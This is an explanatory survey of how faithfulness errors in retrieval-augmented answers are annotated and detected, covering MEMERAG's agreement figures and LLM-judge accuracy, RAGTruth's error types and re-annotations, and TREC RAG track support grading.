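TofuEval's categories did not work well for question answering at first. In a pilot with ten English answers, three annotators labelled each sentence as supported or as one of seven kinds of mistake, six of them from TofuEval. Their agreement was very low. The researchers then reduced the list to opinion stated as fact, wrong conclusions and other mistakes, but agreement, measured by AC1, reached only 0.45.

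After studying the disagreements, Cruz Blandón and colleagues made four changes:

- They added "challenging to determine" for sentences that annotators could not settle.
- They separated the coarse verdict from the fine label.
- They made annotators follow a flow chart, so that everyone reasoned in the same order.
- They replaced the names of the fine labels with numbers, because annotators could misread the names.

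AC1 for the coarse verdict then rose to 0.81. Part of the increase comes from an easier measure, because annotators in the earlier round had to agree on the kind of mistake, whereas the 0.81 covers only the three coarse labels. Two annotators who rejected a sentence for different reasons now counted as agreeing. The researchers also introduced the changes over several rounds of calibration, so nobody can tell how much the flow chart itself contributed.

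The finished scheme's fine labels allow a fairer comparison with the pilot. In a later set of 226 English sentences, AC1 over ten fine labels was 0.41, close to the pilot's 0.45 even though annotators had more than twice as many labels to choose from. The new procedure may therefore have improved agreement on the categories too, though by much less than the rise from 0.45 to 0.81 suggests.

### Agreement on the verdict and on the category

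The main dataset has only 10 questions per language labelled by three annotators, or 13 to 31 sentences. Cruz Blandón and colleagues therefore built an extended set, MEMERAG-Ext, with 150 questions per language and five annotators for every sentence. They removed the "challenging to determine" option so that annotators had to decide. The table gives AC1 for both sets.

| | Main set, sentences | Coarse | Fine | Extended set, sentences | Coarse | Fine |
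|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 226 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| German | 31 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 272 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Spanish | 20 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 276 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| French | 23 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 370 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Hindi | 17 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 208 | 0.91 | 0.33 |

MEMERAG describes the extended results as in line with the main ones. The gap between coarse and fine labels does appear in every language in both sets, but the coarse figures for French and German are clearly lower in the larger set. The missing third option can hardly explain the French drop, since annotators had used it for only 1 of the 540 French sentences in the main set. More likely, 23 sentences were too few for a stable figure.

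The same annotators agreed more when they labelled each sentence's relevance as "directly answers the question", "adds context to the answer" or "unrelated to the question". In the extended set, their AC1 for these three labels was 0.79 to 0.97, so carelessness doesn't explain their low agreement on the fine-grained faithfulness labels. Three labels are easier than ten, but the difference suggests that the faithfulness categories are themselves hard to apply.

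The fine figures do not show how reliable the departure categories are, because they also cover the kinds of support. An annotator who marks a sentence as a direct paraphrase disagrees with one who marks it as a logical conclusion, although both accept it. A rough calculation for the extended Hindi set shows how much this matters:

1. With ten labels, AC1's term for chance agreement cannot exceed 0.1. A fine AC1 of 0.33 therefore means that at most 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.1, or 40%, of annotator pairs chose the same fine label.
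2. Raw agreement is never below AC1, so at least 91% of pairs gave the same coarse label.
3. At least 51% of pairs thus agreed on the verdict but chose different fine labels.
4. About 26% of the Hindi sentences in the main set were unsupported. If the share was similar in the extended set, pairs who both rejected a sentence make up at most 26% of all pairs.
5. At least 25% of all pairs must therefore have accepted the sentence and disagreed about how the passages supported it.

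In Hindi, at least about half of the disagreement hidden by the coarse label is over kinds of support, which matter little to someone looking for errors. The same calculation gives no firm answer for German or French, where the gap between coarse and fine agreement is smaller. A better measure would cover only sentences that the annotators agreed to reject, as FRANK's kappa of 0.39 for news summaries does. MEMERAG does not report one.

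MEMERAG attributes the low agreement on the fine-grained labels to ambiguity in the guidelines. Because the ambiguity survived a lot of refinement, the paper suggests that the task may have some "irreducible subjectivity". On this view, each label has a probability of being picked for a sentence by a randomly chosen annotator, and no single label is correct. The paper suggests comparing these probabilities with the spread of labels that an LLM judge gives when it labels the same sentence repeatedly.

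The argument is only partly convincing, because some causes of disagreement look fixable. A rule that mis-referencing takes priority over contradiction would settle the case of the 240 Tavazine patients. Other disagreements depend on what annotators know. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) gives the example of a claim that treats "the green jacket" as the winner of the Masters Tournament. Only readers who know golf can consider it fully supported. Guidelines could state what background knowledge annotators may use, although no list would cover everything. Disagreement over the claim that two trials had "similar results" is harder to resolve, since any threshold for "similar" would be arbitrary.

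Users of the data can choose how to treat such cases. Cruz Blandón and colleagues describe two released versions of the extended set, one with all five annotators' labels and another with the majority label. The majority label is more reliable than one person's judgment, but it makes a three-to-two split look the same as a unanimous verdict.

### Departures in each language

Across the five languages, annotators found 730 unsupported sentences, or 31% of all sentences. Cruz Blandón and colleagues report each category as a percentage of all sentences in a language. The table converts these percentages into counts, with each category's share of that language's unsupported sentences in brackets.

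| | English | German | Spanish | French | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added information | 28 (22%) | 45 (36%) | 90 (49%) | 81 (40%) | 52 (58%) |
| Contradiction | 18 (14%) | 53 (42%) | 47 (25%) | 32 (16%) | 25 (28%) |
| Mis-referencing | 6 (5%) | 14 (11%) | 13 (7%) | 20 (10%) | 1 (1%) |
| Nuance shift | 27 (21%) | 3 (2%) | 24 (13%) | 30 (15%) | 6 (7%) |
| Opinion as fact | 2 (2%) | 3 (2%) | 1 (1%) | 12 (6%) | 1 (1%) |
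| Wrong reasoning | 40 (32%) | 3 (2%) | 8 (4%) | 10 (5%) | 1 (1%) |
| Other mistake | 5 (4%) | 4 (3%) | 2 (1%) | 19 (9%) | 4 (4%) |
| All unsupported | 126 | 125 | 185 | 204 | 90 |
| Share of all sentences | 31.5% | 26.7% | 32.9% | 37.8% | 25.6% |

Added information is the largest category overall, with 296 sentences, followed by contradictions with 175. In English, however, the most common departure is wrong reasoning, with 40 sentences, compared with 22 in the other four languages combined. A developer would therefore concentrate on reasoning errors after seeing only the English data, but on additions after seeing only the Hindi data.

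Cruz Blandón and colleagues attribute these differences to the questions and to how accurate the models were in each language. The questions are not translations of one another, so one language may have harder ones, and the differences do not show that models reason worse in English. Results for individual models also follow no consistent pattern across languages. One model, identified only by a letter, had 12% unsupported sentences in German and 41% in French, while another had 35% in English and 20% in French.

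One of the five models wrote 743 of the 2,322 sentences, although it answered only a fifth of the questions, so its longer answers count for more than the other models' in every figure based on sentences. Spanish answers were also longer than English ones, averaging 52 words against 30.

A further possible cause is that each language had its own annotators, who may have used the labels differently. The kinds of support make this plausible:

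| Share of all sentences (%) | Direct paraphrase | Logical conclusion | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.5 | 41.2 | 15.5 |
| German | 41.7 | 28.2 | 1.3 |
| Spanish | 25.0 | 30.4 | 10.3 |
| French | 33.7 | 28.0 | 0.4 |
| Hindi | 40.7 | 5.7 | 27.4 |

According to the labels, the same five models, given the same instructions, paraphrased their passages five times as often in German as in English. Different questions could account for some of this gap, but it seems more likely that the English annotators labeled sentences as logical conclusions that the German annotators would have labeled as paraphrases. A similar difference in labeling might explain why wrong reasoning is so common in English. High agreement within each language cannot rule this out, because annotators can apply a label consistently within one language but differently from annotators in another. Testing this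 would require bilingual annotators to label the same answers in two languages.

Opinion as fact is rare in every language, with 19 sentences in total, 12 of them French. The instructions to the answering models may have encouraged this error. They asked for concise answers and told the models to avoid phrases such as "According to the passages", which might lead a model to drop "according to Reis" as well. This is only an inference, since the instruction does not forbid naming a person and nobody compared answers written with and without it. Any effect was small in absolute terms. Wikipedia passages probably contain fewer personal opinions than the interviews in TofuEval, so models had fewer chances to make this error.

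### How the prompt changes an LLM judge's accuracy

Cruz Blandón and colleagues tested four models as judges, each with four prompts. The basic prompt asked whether the passages supported a sentence. The second also asked the judge to write out its reasoning first, the third added conditions from the annotation guidelines for rejecting a sentence, and the fourth added both. The judges chose only between "supported" and "not supported", and the researchers left out sentences that annotators had found challenging to determine. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, averaged over the five languages.

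| Prompt | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 32B | Llama 3.2 90B | Llama 3.2 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 59.7 | 66.7 | 58.0 | 55.4 |
| Reasoning | 61.4 | 68.8 | 59.9 | 62.5 |
| Guidelines | 71.6 | 72.6 | 62.8 | 57.9 |
| Guidelines and reasoning | 71.7 | 71.8 | 64.4 | 61.6 |

Guidelines raised GPT-4o mini's score by 12 points, from slightly above chance to about the same level as Qwen. The researchers' explanation is that a judge without explicit criteria relies on its general knowledge and may assess support differently from the annotators. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 11B, gained more from writing out its reasoning than from the guidelines.

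The guidelines prompt has weaknesses that may have made the judge somewhat less accurate. One condition requires the judge to reject a sentence that does not address the question. This is a test of relevance, and the prompt does not include the question. The judge also sees only one sentence of the answer, so it may be unable to resolve a pronoun such as "she". No condition covers opinions presented as facts.

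### Which departures the judges missed

The table gives each judge's recall by category, as counts of the unsupported sentences that it caught. "Full prompt" means guidelines and reasoning.

| | GPT-4o mini, English, basic prompt | GPT-4o mini, English, full prompt | GPT-4o mini, French, full prompt | Llama 3.2 90B, French, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added information | 9 of 28 | 17 of 28 | 55 of 81 | 27 of 81 |
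| Contradiction | 8 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 21 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| Mis-referencing | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 7 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Nuance shift | 2 of 27 | 5 of 27 | 8 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Opinion as fact | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 8 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Wrong reasoning | 12 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Other mistake | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 16 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| All unsupported | 33 of 126 | 59 of 126 | 123 of 204 | 69 of 204 |
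| Supported sentences wrongly rejected | 17 of 261 | 26 of 261 | 43 of 335 | 25 of 335 |

With the full prompt, GPT-4o mini found only 19% of nuance shifts in English and 27% in French, compared with 61% and 68% of additions. Additions stand out, as they did in TofuEval, because they introduce new names and events, while a nuance shift keeps nearly all the passage's words and might only change "may prevent" to "prevents". Mis-referencing was also hard to detect, perhaps because every detail in such a sentence appears somewhere in the passages.

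Cruz Blandón and colleagues describe the French results differently, concluding that both judges struggled most with added information, which made up 32% of GPT-4o mini's misses and 40% of Llama's. Additions do account for the most misses because they are the most common departure, but the judges were still much more likely to miss a given nuance shift than a given addition.

Many of these counts are too small for firm conclusions. For GPT-4o mini in French, the 95% confidence interval is about 14% to 44% for nuance shifts and 57% to 77% for added information, so the difference between those two categories is unlikely to be chance. French has only ten examples of wrong reasoning, so the interval for that category is wide, from 49% to 94%. The judge's scores of 80% in French and 53% in English for wrong reasoning may therefore not reflect a real difference between the languages.

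The labels are uncertain too. One annotator assigned most of them, and a sentence that one person calls a nuance shift may seem an acceptable paraphrase to another. In some of the judges' apparent misses, their labels may match the labels most people would give. This is more likely for nuance shifts than for plain additions, so the judges' true accuracy on nuance shifts may be somewhat higher than the table shows.

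The judges also rejected some sentences that the passages supported. GPT-4o mini rejected 43 such sentences in French, of which 30 were logical conclusions and 12 were direct paraphrases. It accepted 93% of the paraphrases but only 80% of the conclusions. An operator who removed every rejected sentence would therefore lose some valid inferences, which are often the most useful part of an answer built from several passages.

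### Results with newer judges

Later studies have tested stronger judges on the same data. Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, asked each judge to choose among FRANK's error categories and explain its choice, but scored only whether it found an error. Qwen2.5-72B scored 75.6 to 81.0% across the five languages. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a specialized detector trained only on English, scored 79.1% in English but 66.1% in French. Translating the material into English first usually lowered scores in German, Spanish and French, but in Hindi it raised the scores of all four models tested, by 0.7 to 4.1 points.

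Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, split the verdict into many smaller questions. A model lists aspects of support, such as attribution to sources, and writes several questions about each. One question, which is relevant to nuance shifts, is how well the answer reflects the certainty of the evidence. The judge scores the answer on every question from 1 to 10, and a small neural network trained on the English annotations combines the average scores for each aspect into a verdict.

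With Qwen3-235B as the judge, this method averaged 81.6% across the four other languages, compared with 76.7% for a basic prompt and 78.0% for the annotation guidelines. The guidelines added only about one point, compared with 12 for GPT-4o mini. The open model gpt-oss-120b scored about 81% with the basic prompt, and the smaller questions added almost nothing. Explaining what counts as support seems to help strong judges less.

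The most recent results, from Liu and colleagues, are lower. GPT-6.1 scored 73.5% on average, and the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B scored 74.1%. Jev, a model that outputs only the probability of each verdict, scored 69.0% at about one-sixtieth of GPT-6.1's cost. These figures probably understate what the models can do. The researchers ran GPT-6.1 at low reasoning effort, turned off Qwen's reasoning and asked both for one-word verdicts. They also combined the judgment of support with one of relevance, so a faithful sentence failed if the judge considered it irrelevant.

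Human disagreement limits how high any judge can score. The extended set can be used to estimate how well a second annotator would do against the first. In French, the coarse AC1 is 0.72, and about 38% of sentences in the main set are unsupported. If that share also holds in the extended set, the chance term is 2 × 0.38 × 0.62 = 0.47 and raw agreement is 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.47 = 0.85. Two annotators would then disagree on 15% of sentences. If those disagreements are divided evenly between the two directions, the second annotator's balanced accuracy is about 84%.

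| Balanced accuracy (%) | English | German | Spanish | French | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second annotator (estimate) | 89 | 81 | 94 | 84 | 93 |
| GPT-4o mini, full prompt (Cruz Blandón and colleagues) | 68 | 74 | 70 | 74 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alfano and colleagues) | 80 | 76 | 81 | 76 | 77 |
| Qwen3-235B, smaller questions (Sheth and colleagues) | – | 80 | 80 | 84 | 82 |
| GPT-6.1, one-word verdict (Liu and colleagues) | 72 | 73 | 73 | 74 | 75 |

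In German and French, the best judge in the table does about as well as a second annotator would, so higher scores in those languages might only mean that a judge had learned one annotator's habits. In Spanish and Hindi, where annotators agreed more often on the verdict, the best judge is more than ten points behind a second annotator.

These three later studies report their MEMERAG scores by language, not by category, so it is unknown whether newer judges still overlook most nuance shifts, as GPT-4o mini did. This can't be inferred from the overall scores, because a judge could miss all 90 nuance shifts in MEMERAG and still catch 88% of the unsupported sentences.

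## RAGTruth: conflict, baseless information and what re-annotation found

RAGTruth's annotators chose among four types of departure, compared with MEMERAG's seven, but they marked the exact words at fault. They annotated almost 18,000 answers, and the dataset became a popular test for programs that detect departures. Two later groups re-annotated parts of it. One marked about three times as many spans as the original annotators, and the other about ten times as many. Some of the new spans are clear errors that the first annotators missed, while whether others count as errors depends on how strictly a reader judges an inference.

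### Conflict or baseless, evident or subtle

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates content that conflicts with the context from "baseless" content, meaning added information, and divides each kind into evident and subtle cases.

| Type | Definition | Context | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Directly contradicts the context and is easy to check, like a wrong number or a misspelled name | Most of about 500 injured people went to Kathmandu by road | A team airlifted 500 injured people to Kathmandu |
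| Subtle conflict | Changes the intended meaning, often through a term with different implications or severity | A law denies protection to "disparaging" trademarks | The law prohibits "disqualified" trademarks |
| Evident baseless information | Adds invented details | A couple divorced in 1968 | The couple divorced in 1968 "but later reconciled" |
| Subtle baseless information | Adds inferred details, insights or sentiments, such as assumptions or common norms | A recipe calls for onions | The recipe calls for "cooked onions" |

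"Evident" has different meanings for conflicts and baseless information. A conflict is evident if a reader can easily verify it, while baseless information is evident if it is invented rather than inferred. Niu and colleagues also describe the evident types as more severe, but neither definition measures harm.

Some of the published examples could be labelled either "evident" or "subtle". One customer review praises a restaurant's "amazing happy hour", and the model's overview adds that it runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. The annotators labelled this subtle baseless information, although the definition of that type excludes explicit facts such as exact hours. In another example, a passage recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for good pictures and between 24 and 30 weeks for the best ones. The answer gives 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures". The annotators called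 this an evident conflict, but the error is calling the wider range "best" instead of "good", so "subtle" would have been at least as suitable.

### Three tasks, six models and two annotators

Six models each responded to 2,965 prompts across three tasks. For question answering, the researchers took everyday questions from MS MARCO, a dataset of web-search questions, with three passages each. The models had to answer using only the passages or say that they couldn't answer. For the data-to-text task, the models described a restaurant or nightlife business from a structured record and up to three customer reviews. The third task was to summarize news articles.

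| | Answers | With a departure (%) | Marked spans | Spans flagged as possibly true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 5,934 | 29.1 | 2,927 | 846 (29%) |
| Data-to-text | 6,198 | 68.6 | 9,290 | 907 (10%) |
| News summaries | 5,658 | 29.8 | 2,072 | 175 (8%) |
| **All** | **17,790** | **43.1** | **14,289** | **1,928 (13%)** |

Almost two-thirds of the spans come from the business descriptions, so RAGTruth's overall figures are a poor guide to question answering.

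The annotators had degrees in English, communications or related fields. Each page of their labelling tool showed the context with all six answers. Two annotators labelled every answer independently, and a third review followed if their labels differed considerably. The two annotators agreed on whether an answer departed from the context at all in 91.8% of cases. Their agreement on spans was 78.8%, and disagreements over where spans begin or end may have lowered it.

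These figures include agreement by chance, which can be roughly estimated. If each annotator rejected 43.1% of answers, the share rejected in the final labels, they would agree by chance 0.431² + 0.569² = 51% of the time. Kappa would then be (0.918 − 0.51) / 0.49 = 0.83, well above the 0.58 for FRANK's sentences.

The rates for individual models are out of date, since the models are from 2023. In question answering, annotators marked departures in 4.9% of GPT-4's answers and 51.6% of Llama-2-7B's. In the data-to-text task, the comparison between models also depended on how annotators treated empty fields in the business records. If a record did not specify whether a restaurant had outdoor seating, a model might write that it had none. Annotators marked such statements as evident baseless information and added a flag to show that an empty field was the cause. This flag applies to 209 of GPT-4's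 354 spans but only 69 of GPT-3.5's 384. Without the flagged spans, GPT-4 has 145 and GPT-3.5 has 315.

### Unsupported content that may be true

Niu and colleagues give two examples of unsupported content that may still be true: a local officer's name that does not appear in the article, and a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. The annotators marked such content as a departure but could flag it as "implicit_true".

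The researchers still counted these additions, partly because models often get detailed facts wrong. An operator who accepts plausible background knowledge could drop the flagged spans, which would remove 29% of the spans in question answering but 8% in news summaries.

However, the flag means only that the content may be true, so treating all flagged spans as correct would overstate how often the models' additions were accurate. The flag also does not indicate whether a true addition is harmless.

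### Why question answering has no subtle conflicts

Baseless information was much more common than conflict, especially in question answering. In *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, Yamada and Arase (2026) counted the marked characters of each type in the test data, which contain 900 question-answering outputs and 900 news summaries.

| Marked characters | Question answering | News summaries |
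|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | 2,349 (7%) | 5,812 (32%) |
| Subtle conflict | 0 | 339 (2%) |
| Evident baseless information | 23,441 (75%) | 10,820 (60%) |
| Subtle baseless information | 5,545 (18%) | 1,020 (6%) |

Counting characters makes conflicts look rarer than they are, because an invented clause is usually longer than a changed word, but it can't explain a count of zero. If one answer in 100 had contained a subtle conflict and annotators had found them all, the chance of seeing none in 900 answers would be about 0.01%. At one in 300, the chance would be only 5%. These figures are approximate because each question has six answers, and different models may make errors on the same passage.

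The models may really have made fewer such errors in this task. A model can answer a simple question by copying a passage closely, but it has to reword a long news article to condense it, which creates more chances to change the meaning.

The annotators seem a more likely cause. They rarely used the label for news summaries either, where 339 characters are only a few sentences. MEMERAG's annotators, by contrast, found nuance shifts, which are close to subtle conflicts, in 27 of 400 English sentences, even though most of its models were newer. The ultrasound answer also came from the question-answering task, which suggests that RAGTruth's annotators labelled some changes of nuance as evident conflict. They probably left others unmarked, since later reviewers found many such changes in the same test data.

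### What two re-annotations added

The company Blue Guardrails published new labels for 408 answers from the question-answering and summarization test data in *ragtruth-plus-plus* (2025), usually called RAGTruth++. According to Yu and colleagues, two annotators independently reviewed each answer. The number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865, or from about one for every five answers to about two per answer.

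Yu and colleagues then built RAGTruth-Enhance, which covers all three tasks and 2,675 answers. A language model flagged 1,546 answers for which its judgment differed from the original labels. Two of the researchers independently reviewed each flagged answer and settled their disagreements by discussion. The other answers kept their original labels. In a random check of 70 of these, more than 98% of the labels were correct.

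The new labels contain about three times as many spans and 1.68 times as many answers with a departure. The original annotators had marked nothing in 676 of these answers. Yu and colleagues sorted the 3,540 added spans by type.

| Category | New spans | Context | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalization | 1,367 (38.6%) | Turkey is the easiest place to enter Syria | Turkey is "a common route to Syria" |
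| Numeric or logical inconsistency | 900 (25.4%) | 100 people fell ill, 95 of them passengers and 5 crew | "100 passengers and 5 crew" fell ill |
| Inference stated as fact | 621 (17.5%) | To win a lawsuit, a fraternity would need to establish damages | The fraternity "cannot demonstrate actual financial harm" |
| Prior knowledge | 286 (8.1%) | The plaintiff is "Joe Doe" | The plaintiff is "John Doe" |
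| Other | 366 (10.3%) | | |

Most of these categories describe what is wrong with the answer, but "prior knowledge" describes a presumed cause. "John Doe" is a common placeholder name in American legal cases, so the model probably reproduced it from its training data. A reviewer who didn't think of that explanation might have labelled the same mistake "other".

### Missed errors or a stricter standard

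The original annotators missed some errors. "100 passengers and 5 crew" is wrong, and RAGTruth's definition of evident conflict includes incorrect numbers and misspelled names. If the published example is typical, the numeric and logical inconsistencies alone, about a quarter of the new spans, should have been in the first set of labels.

The working conditions help explain such oversights. Each page had six answers averaging 131 words each and a context averaging 381 words, and a single changed word could be an error. The annotators could have missed many errors despite their high agreement, because two people who both overlook a wrong number count as agreeing.

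Other new spans look more like the result of a stricter standard. If Turkey is the easiest place to enter Syria, many readers would accept that it is a common route, although the article does not establish how many people use it. The written rules may not have changed, since RAGTruth's definition of subtle baseless information already covers inferred details, but annotators can apply the same rule more or less strictly.

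The two re-annotations also seem to differ in strictness. Yu and colleagues ran their own detector, RT4CHART, on both sets. Its precision is the share of its rejections that the labels confirm, so dividing precision by recall shows how many answers the annotators rejected for each one that the detector rejected:

| | Precision | Recall | Rejected by annotators per 100 rejected by the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
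| RAGTruth++ | 0.845 | 0.718 | 118 |
| RAGTruth-Enhance, question answering | 0.735 | 0.892 | 82 |
| RAGTruth-Enhance, news summaries | 0.668 | 0.829 | 81 |

RAGTruth++'s annotators were thus stricter than the detector, while RAGTruth-Enhance's reviewers were more lenient. The choice of answers may explain part of the difference. The 408 answers in RAGTruth++ are not a typical sample, because they originally had an average of 0.21 marked spans each, about half the average of 0.43 for these two tasks in the full dataset.

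A model may have influenced the reviewers' labels in RAGTruth-Enhance as well. The reviewers saw only answers whose original labels the auditor had disagreed with, so they could infer that a model had found something wrong. Yu and colleagues also give 1,546 both as the number of flagged answers and as the number whose final labels differ from the originals. Taken literally, this means the reviewers never fully sided with the original annotators against the model. The wording may be loose, but a review that upheld every objection would be weak evidence that the objections were right. After discussion, disputes remained in fewer than 0.5% of the reviewed cases, but there is no figure for how often the two reviewers agreed beforehand.

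This concern does not apply to RAGTruth++, because Yu and colleagues do not mention a model in their account of it. But both groups have an interest in the outcome. Yu and colleagues tested their own detector on the labels they had revised, and the company Blue Guardrails tested its own detector against six others in *Hallucination Detection Comparison*.

Each explanation is probably correct for some of the spans. The wrong numbers and names are oversights. Many of the generalizations are matters of judgment, and the published categories do not specify exactly which ones to mark. It could help to have new annotators judge a mixture of disputed and undisputed spans under RAGTruth's original definitions, without knowing who or what had flagged them.

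### How incomplete labels affect detectors

When a detector finds an error that annotators missed, the finding counts as a false alarm and lowers the detector's score. This may explain some of the poor results in the original tests. Niu and colleagues prompted GPT-4 Turbo to find unsupported spans, and only 18.4% of the characters it flagged were in spans that annotators had marked. They concluded that the model often flagged correct content. But the re-annotations added so many spans that some of those false alarms were probably real departures.

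Training on incomplete labels can also teach a detector to ignore the errors that annotators missed. LettuceDetect, a small model trained on RAGTruth, caught 54.5% of the answers with departures in RAGTruth-Enhance but only 23.3% of those in RAGTruth++. In both sets, more than 90% of the answers it flagged did contain departures.

Detectors trained on RAGTruth also do worse on other data. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) combined 6,461 examples from six datasets with human-marked spans, about 41% of them from RAGTruth. They compared detectors by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if both precision and recall are high.

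| F1 for marked spans | RAGTruth questions | Mu-SHROOM questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, trained on RAGTruth | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The trained model's lead on RAGTruth therefore comes at least partly from having learned that dataset's labelling habits. Mu-SHROOM also differs in subject matter and in how often its answers contain errors, so missing labels may not be the only reason for the drop.

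### Why detectors miss conflicts

Some detectors find baseless information much more easily than conflicts. Yamada and Arase trained a small model to check an answer one word at a time. It hides a word and searches the context for the word that best fits the gap. If even the best match scores below 0.68, it flags the hidden word as unsupported. The table shows the share of marked characters the model caught.

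| Recall (%) | Question answering | News summaries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | 14.0 | 16.6 | 15.8 |
| Subtle conflict | – | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| Evident baseless information | 87.6 | 50.1 | 75.8 |
| Subtle baseless information | 91.2 | 37.7 | 82.9 |

Yamada and Arase attribute this to conflicts resembling the context too closely, like nuance shifts in MEMERAG. In one example, a passage says that a pharmacists' association opposes laws that require or prohibit pharmacists' participation in executions. The answer says that the association "urged" laws prohibiting it. Because the surrounding words were nearly the same, the program matched "urged" to "oppose" with a score of 0.787 and accepted it.

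Whether an error was evident or subtle mattered much less. Niu and colleagues had found evident departures easier to detect, but this program caught slightly more of the subtle ones overall. For baseless information, this is mainly because more of the subtle additions came from question answering, where the program did better on both evident and subtle additions. The subtle conflicts total only 339 characters, of which the program caught about 62, so that rate could easily be different in a larger sample.

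In question answering, the program caught 82.7% of all marked characters even though it missed 86% of those in conflicts, because conflicts made up only 7% of the total. In news summaries, where conflicts were more common and additions were harder to detect, its overall recall fell to 38.0%. High recall on RAGTruth's questions is therefore weak evidence that a detector would notice when an answer reverses a passage's meaning.

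RT4CHART works differently, using a language model to check each claim against the context, but it also does poorly on conflicts. On RAGTruth-Enhance it caught 92.0% of the answers with any departure but correctly identified only 40.9% of those with a contradiction. A contradiction had to be labeled correctly to count, so RT4CHART may have flagged some of the others as baseless. A single prompt to GPT-4o mini, the model RT4CHART uses, identified 27.5% of the answers with a contradiction.

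### Which marked spans a reasoning model missed

Huang and Lane examined the errors of GPT-5-mini, which worked from a prompt and reasoned before answering. Of the 10,066 spans that people had marked across the six datasets, the model flagged 7,542 (74.9%) at least in part. They then had a stronger model, GPT-5.4, explain the 2,524 complete misses.

| GPT-5.4's explanation | Share of missed spans (%) |
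|---|---|
| Labelling error by the human annotators | 64 |
| Overgeneralization | 14 |
| Unsupported detail | 11 |
| Misattribution | 7 |
| Subjective language | 3 |

If GPT-5.4 was right about the labelling errors, about 1,615 of the marked spans should not have been marked. Excluding them would raise the share that GPT-5-mini caught from 75% to 89%. The re-annotations of RAGTruth found the opposite problem, that annotators had marked too little.

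There are good reasons to doubt the 64%, however. No human expert checked GPT-5.4's verdicts, and it may make some of the same errors as GPT-5-mini. If both models missed a slight change of meaning, GPT-5.4 would judge the annotator's correct label to be wrong. For three of the datasets, the researchers also added reference passages retrieved by GPT-5, so some labels may conflict with passages that were not in the original data. The analysis also pools all six datasets, including nearly 2,000 outputs from older summarization systems, so it does not show how many of RAGTruth's labels are wrong.

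Overgeneralization was the most common type of miss that GPT-5.4 attributed to the detector, at about 40%. Unsupported generalization was also the largest category of spans that RAGTruth's annotators had left unmarked, at 39%. The two studies used different data and definitions, but they suggest that both people and models tend to overlook statements that go slightly further than the source.

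## The TREC RAG track: full, partial and no support

MEMERAG and RAGTruth record what kind of error a sentence contains. In the RAG track of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), assessors instead grade whether the cited passage supports all, some or none of each sentence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs TREC, a yearly evaluation in which research groups test their search systems on shared tasks. In the track's first year, 2024, NIST's assessors graded almost 11,000 pairs of sentences and passages. The assessors and GPT-4o agreed least about partial support, so a system's score depends a good deal on how much credit that grade earns.

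### How assessors graded an answer

The organizers took questions from recent Bing search logs and chose ones that call for a long answer, such as how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships. Systems answered from a collection of 113.5 million web passages, typically 500 to 1,000 characters long. Some teams searched the collection themselves, and others used passages the organizers had picked. Each system split its answer into sentences and could cite up to 20 passages for each.

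An assessor then read a sentence and a cited passage and chose one of three grades:

- **Full support:** the passage supports all the information in the sentence.
- **Partial support:** the passage supports some of the information but not the rest.
- **No support:** the passage is completely irrelevant and supports no part of the sentence.

The scale has no separate grade for contradictions. If a passage gives the length of a free trial as 14 days and the answer is "The free trial lasts 30 days", the passage is relevant but conflicts with the only fact in the sentence. An assessor would probably choose "no support", although the definition of that grade doesn't quite fit.

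To cover more questions on a limited budget, the assessors checked only the first passage cited for each sentence. A sentence with no citation automatically counted as "no support". Because of these two rules, TREC's grades do not measure faithfulness to the whole retrieved context. For example, the passages about the two invented migraine trials in the MEMERAG example together fully support the sentence "The Lumerol trial had 240 patients and the Tavazine trial had 180." But the sentence would be graded "partial support" if the answer cited the Lumerol passage first, and "no support" if it cited nothing.

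Soboroff and Awad (2026), in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*, acknowledge that assessors do not check whether the sentence is true or whether another document supports it. They call this "a limited level of hallucination capture".

### Weighted, strict and lenient scores

TREC gives full support a weight of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. With one passage judged per sentence, the two official scores are

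$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{sum of weights}}{\text{sentences with a citation}}\qquad\text{recall}=\frac{\text{sum of weights}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

Suppose an answer has one partly supported sentence, one fully supported sentence and one without a citation. Its precision is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 and its recall is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. One of the organizers' GPT-4o systems had a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.40, which suggests that about four in ten of its sentences had no citation.

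The half weight treats very different faults alike. The Lumerol passage describes a 2019 trial with 240 adults and concludes that the drug "may prevent migraines in adults". An answer could report this in four ways:

| Sentence | Fault | Likely MEMERAG label | TREC grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2019 trial of 240 adults suggests that Lumerol may prevent migraines. | None | Direct paraphrase | Full |
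| A 2019 trial of 240 adults in Spain suggests that Lumerol may prevent migraines. | Added detail | Added information | Partial |
| A 2019 trial of 240 adults shows that Lumerol prevents migraines. | Dropped hedge | Nuance shift | Partial |
| A 2019 trial of 420 adults suggests that Lumerol may prevent migraines. | Wrong number | Contradiction | Partial |

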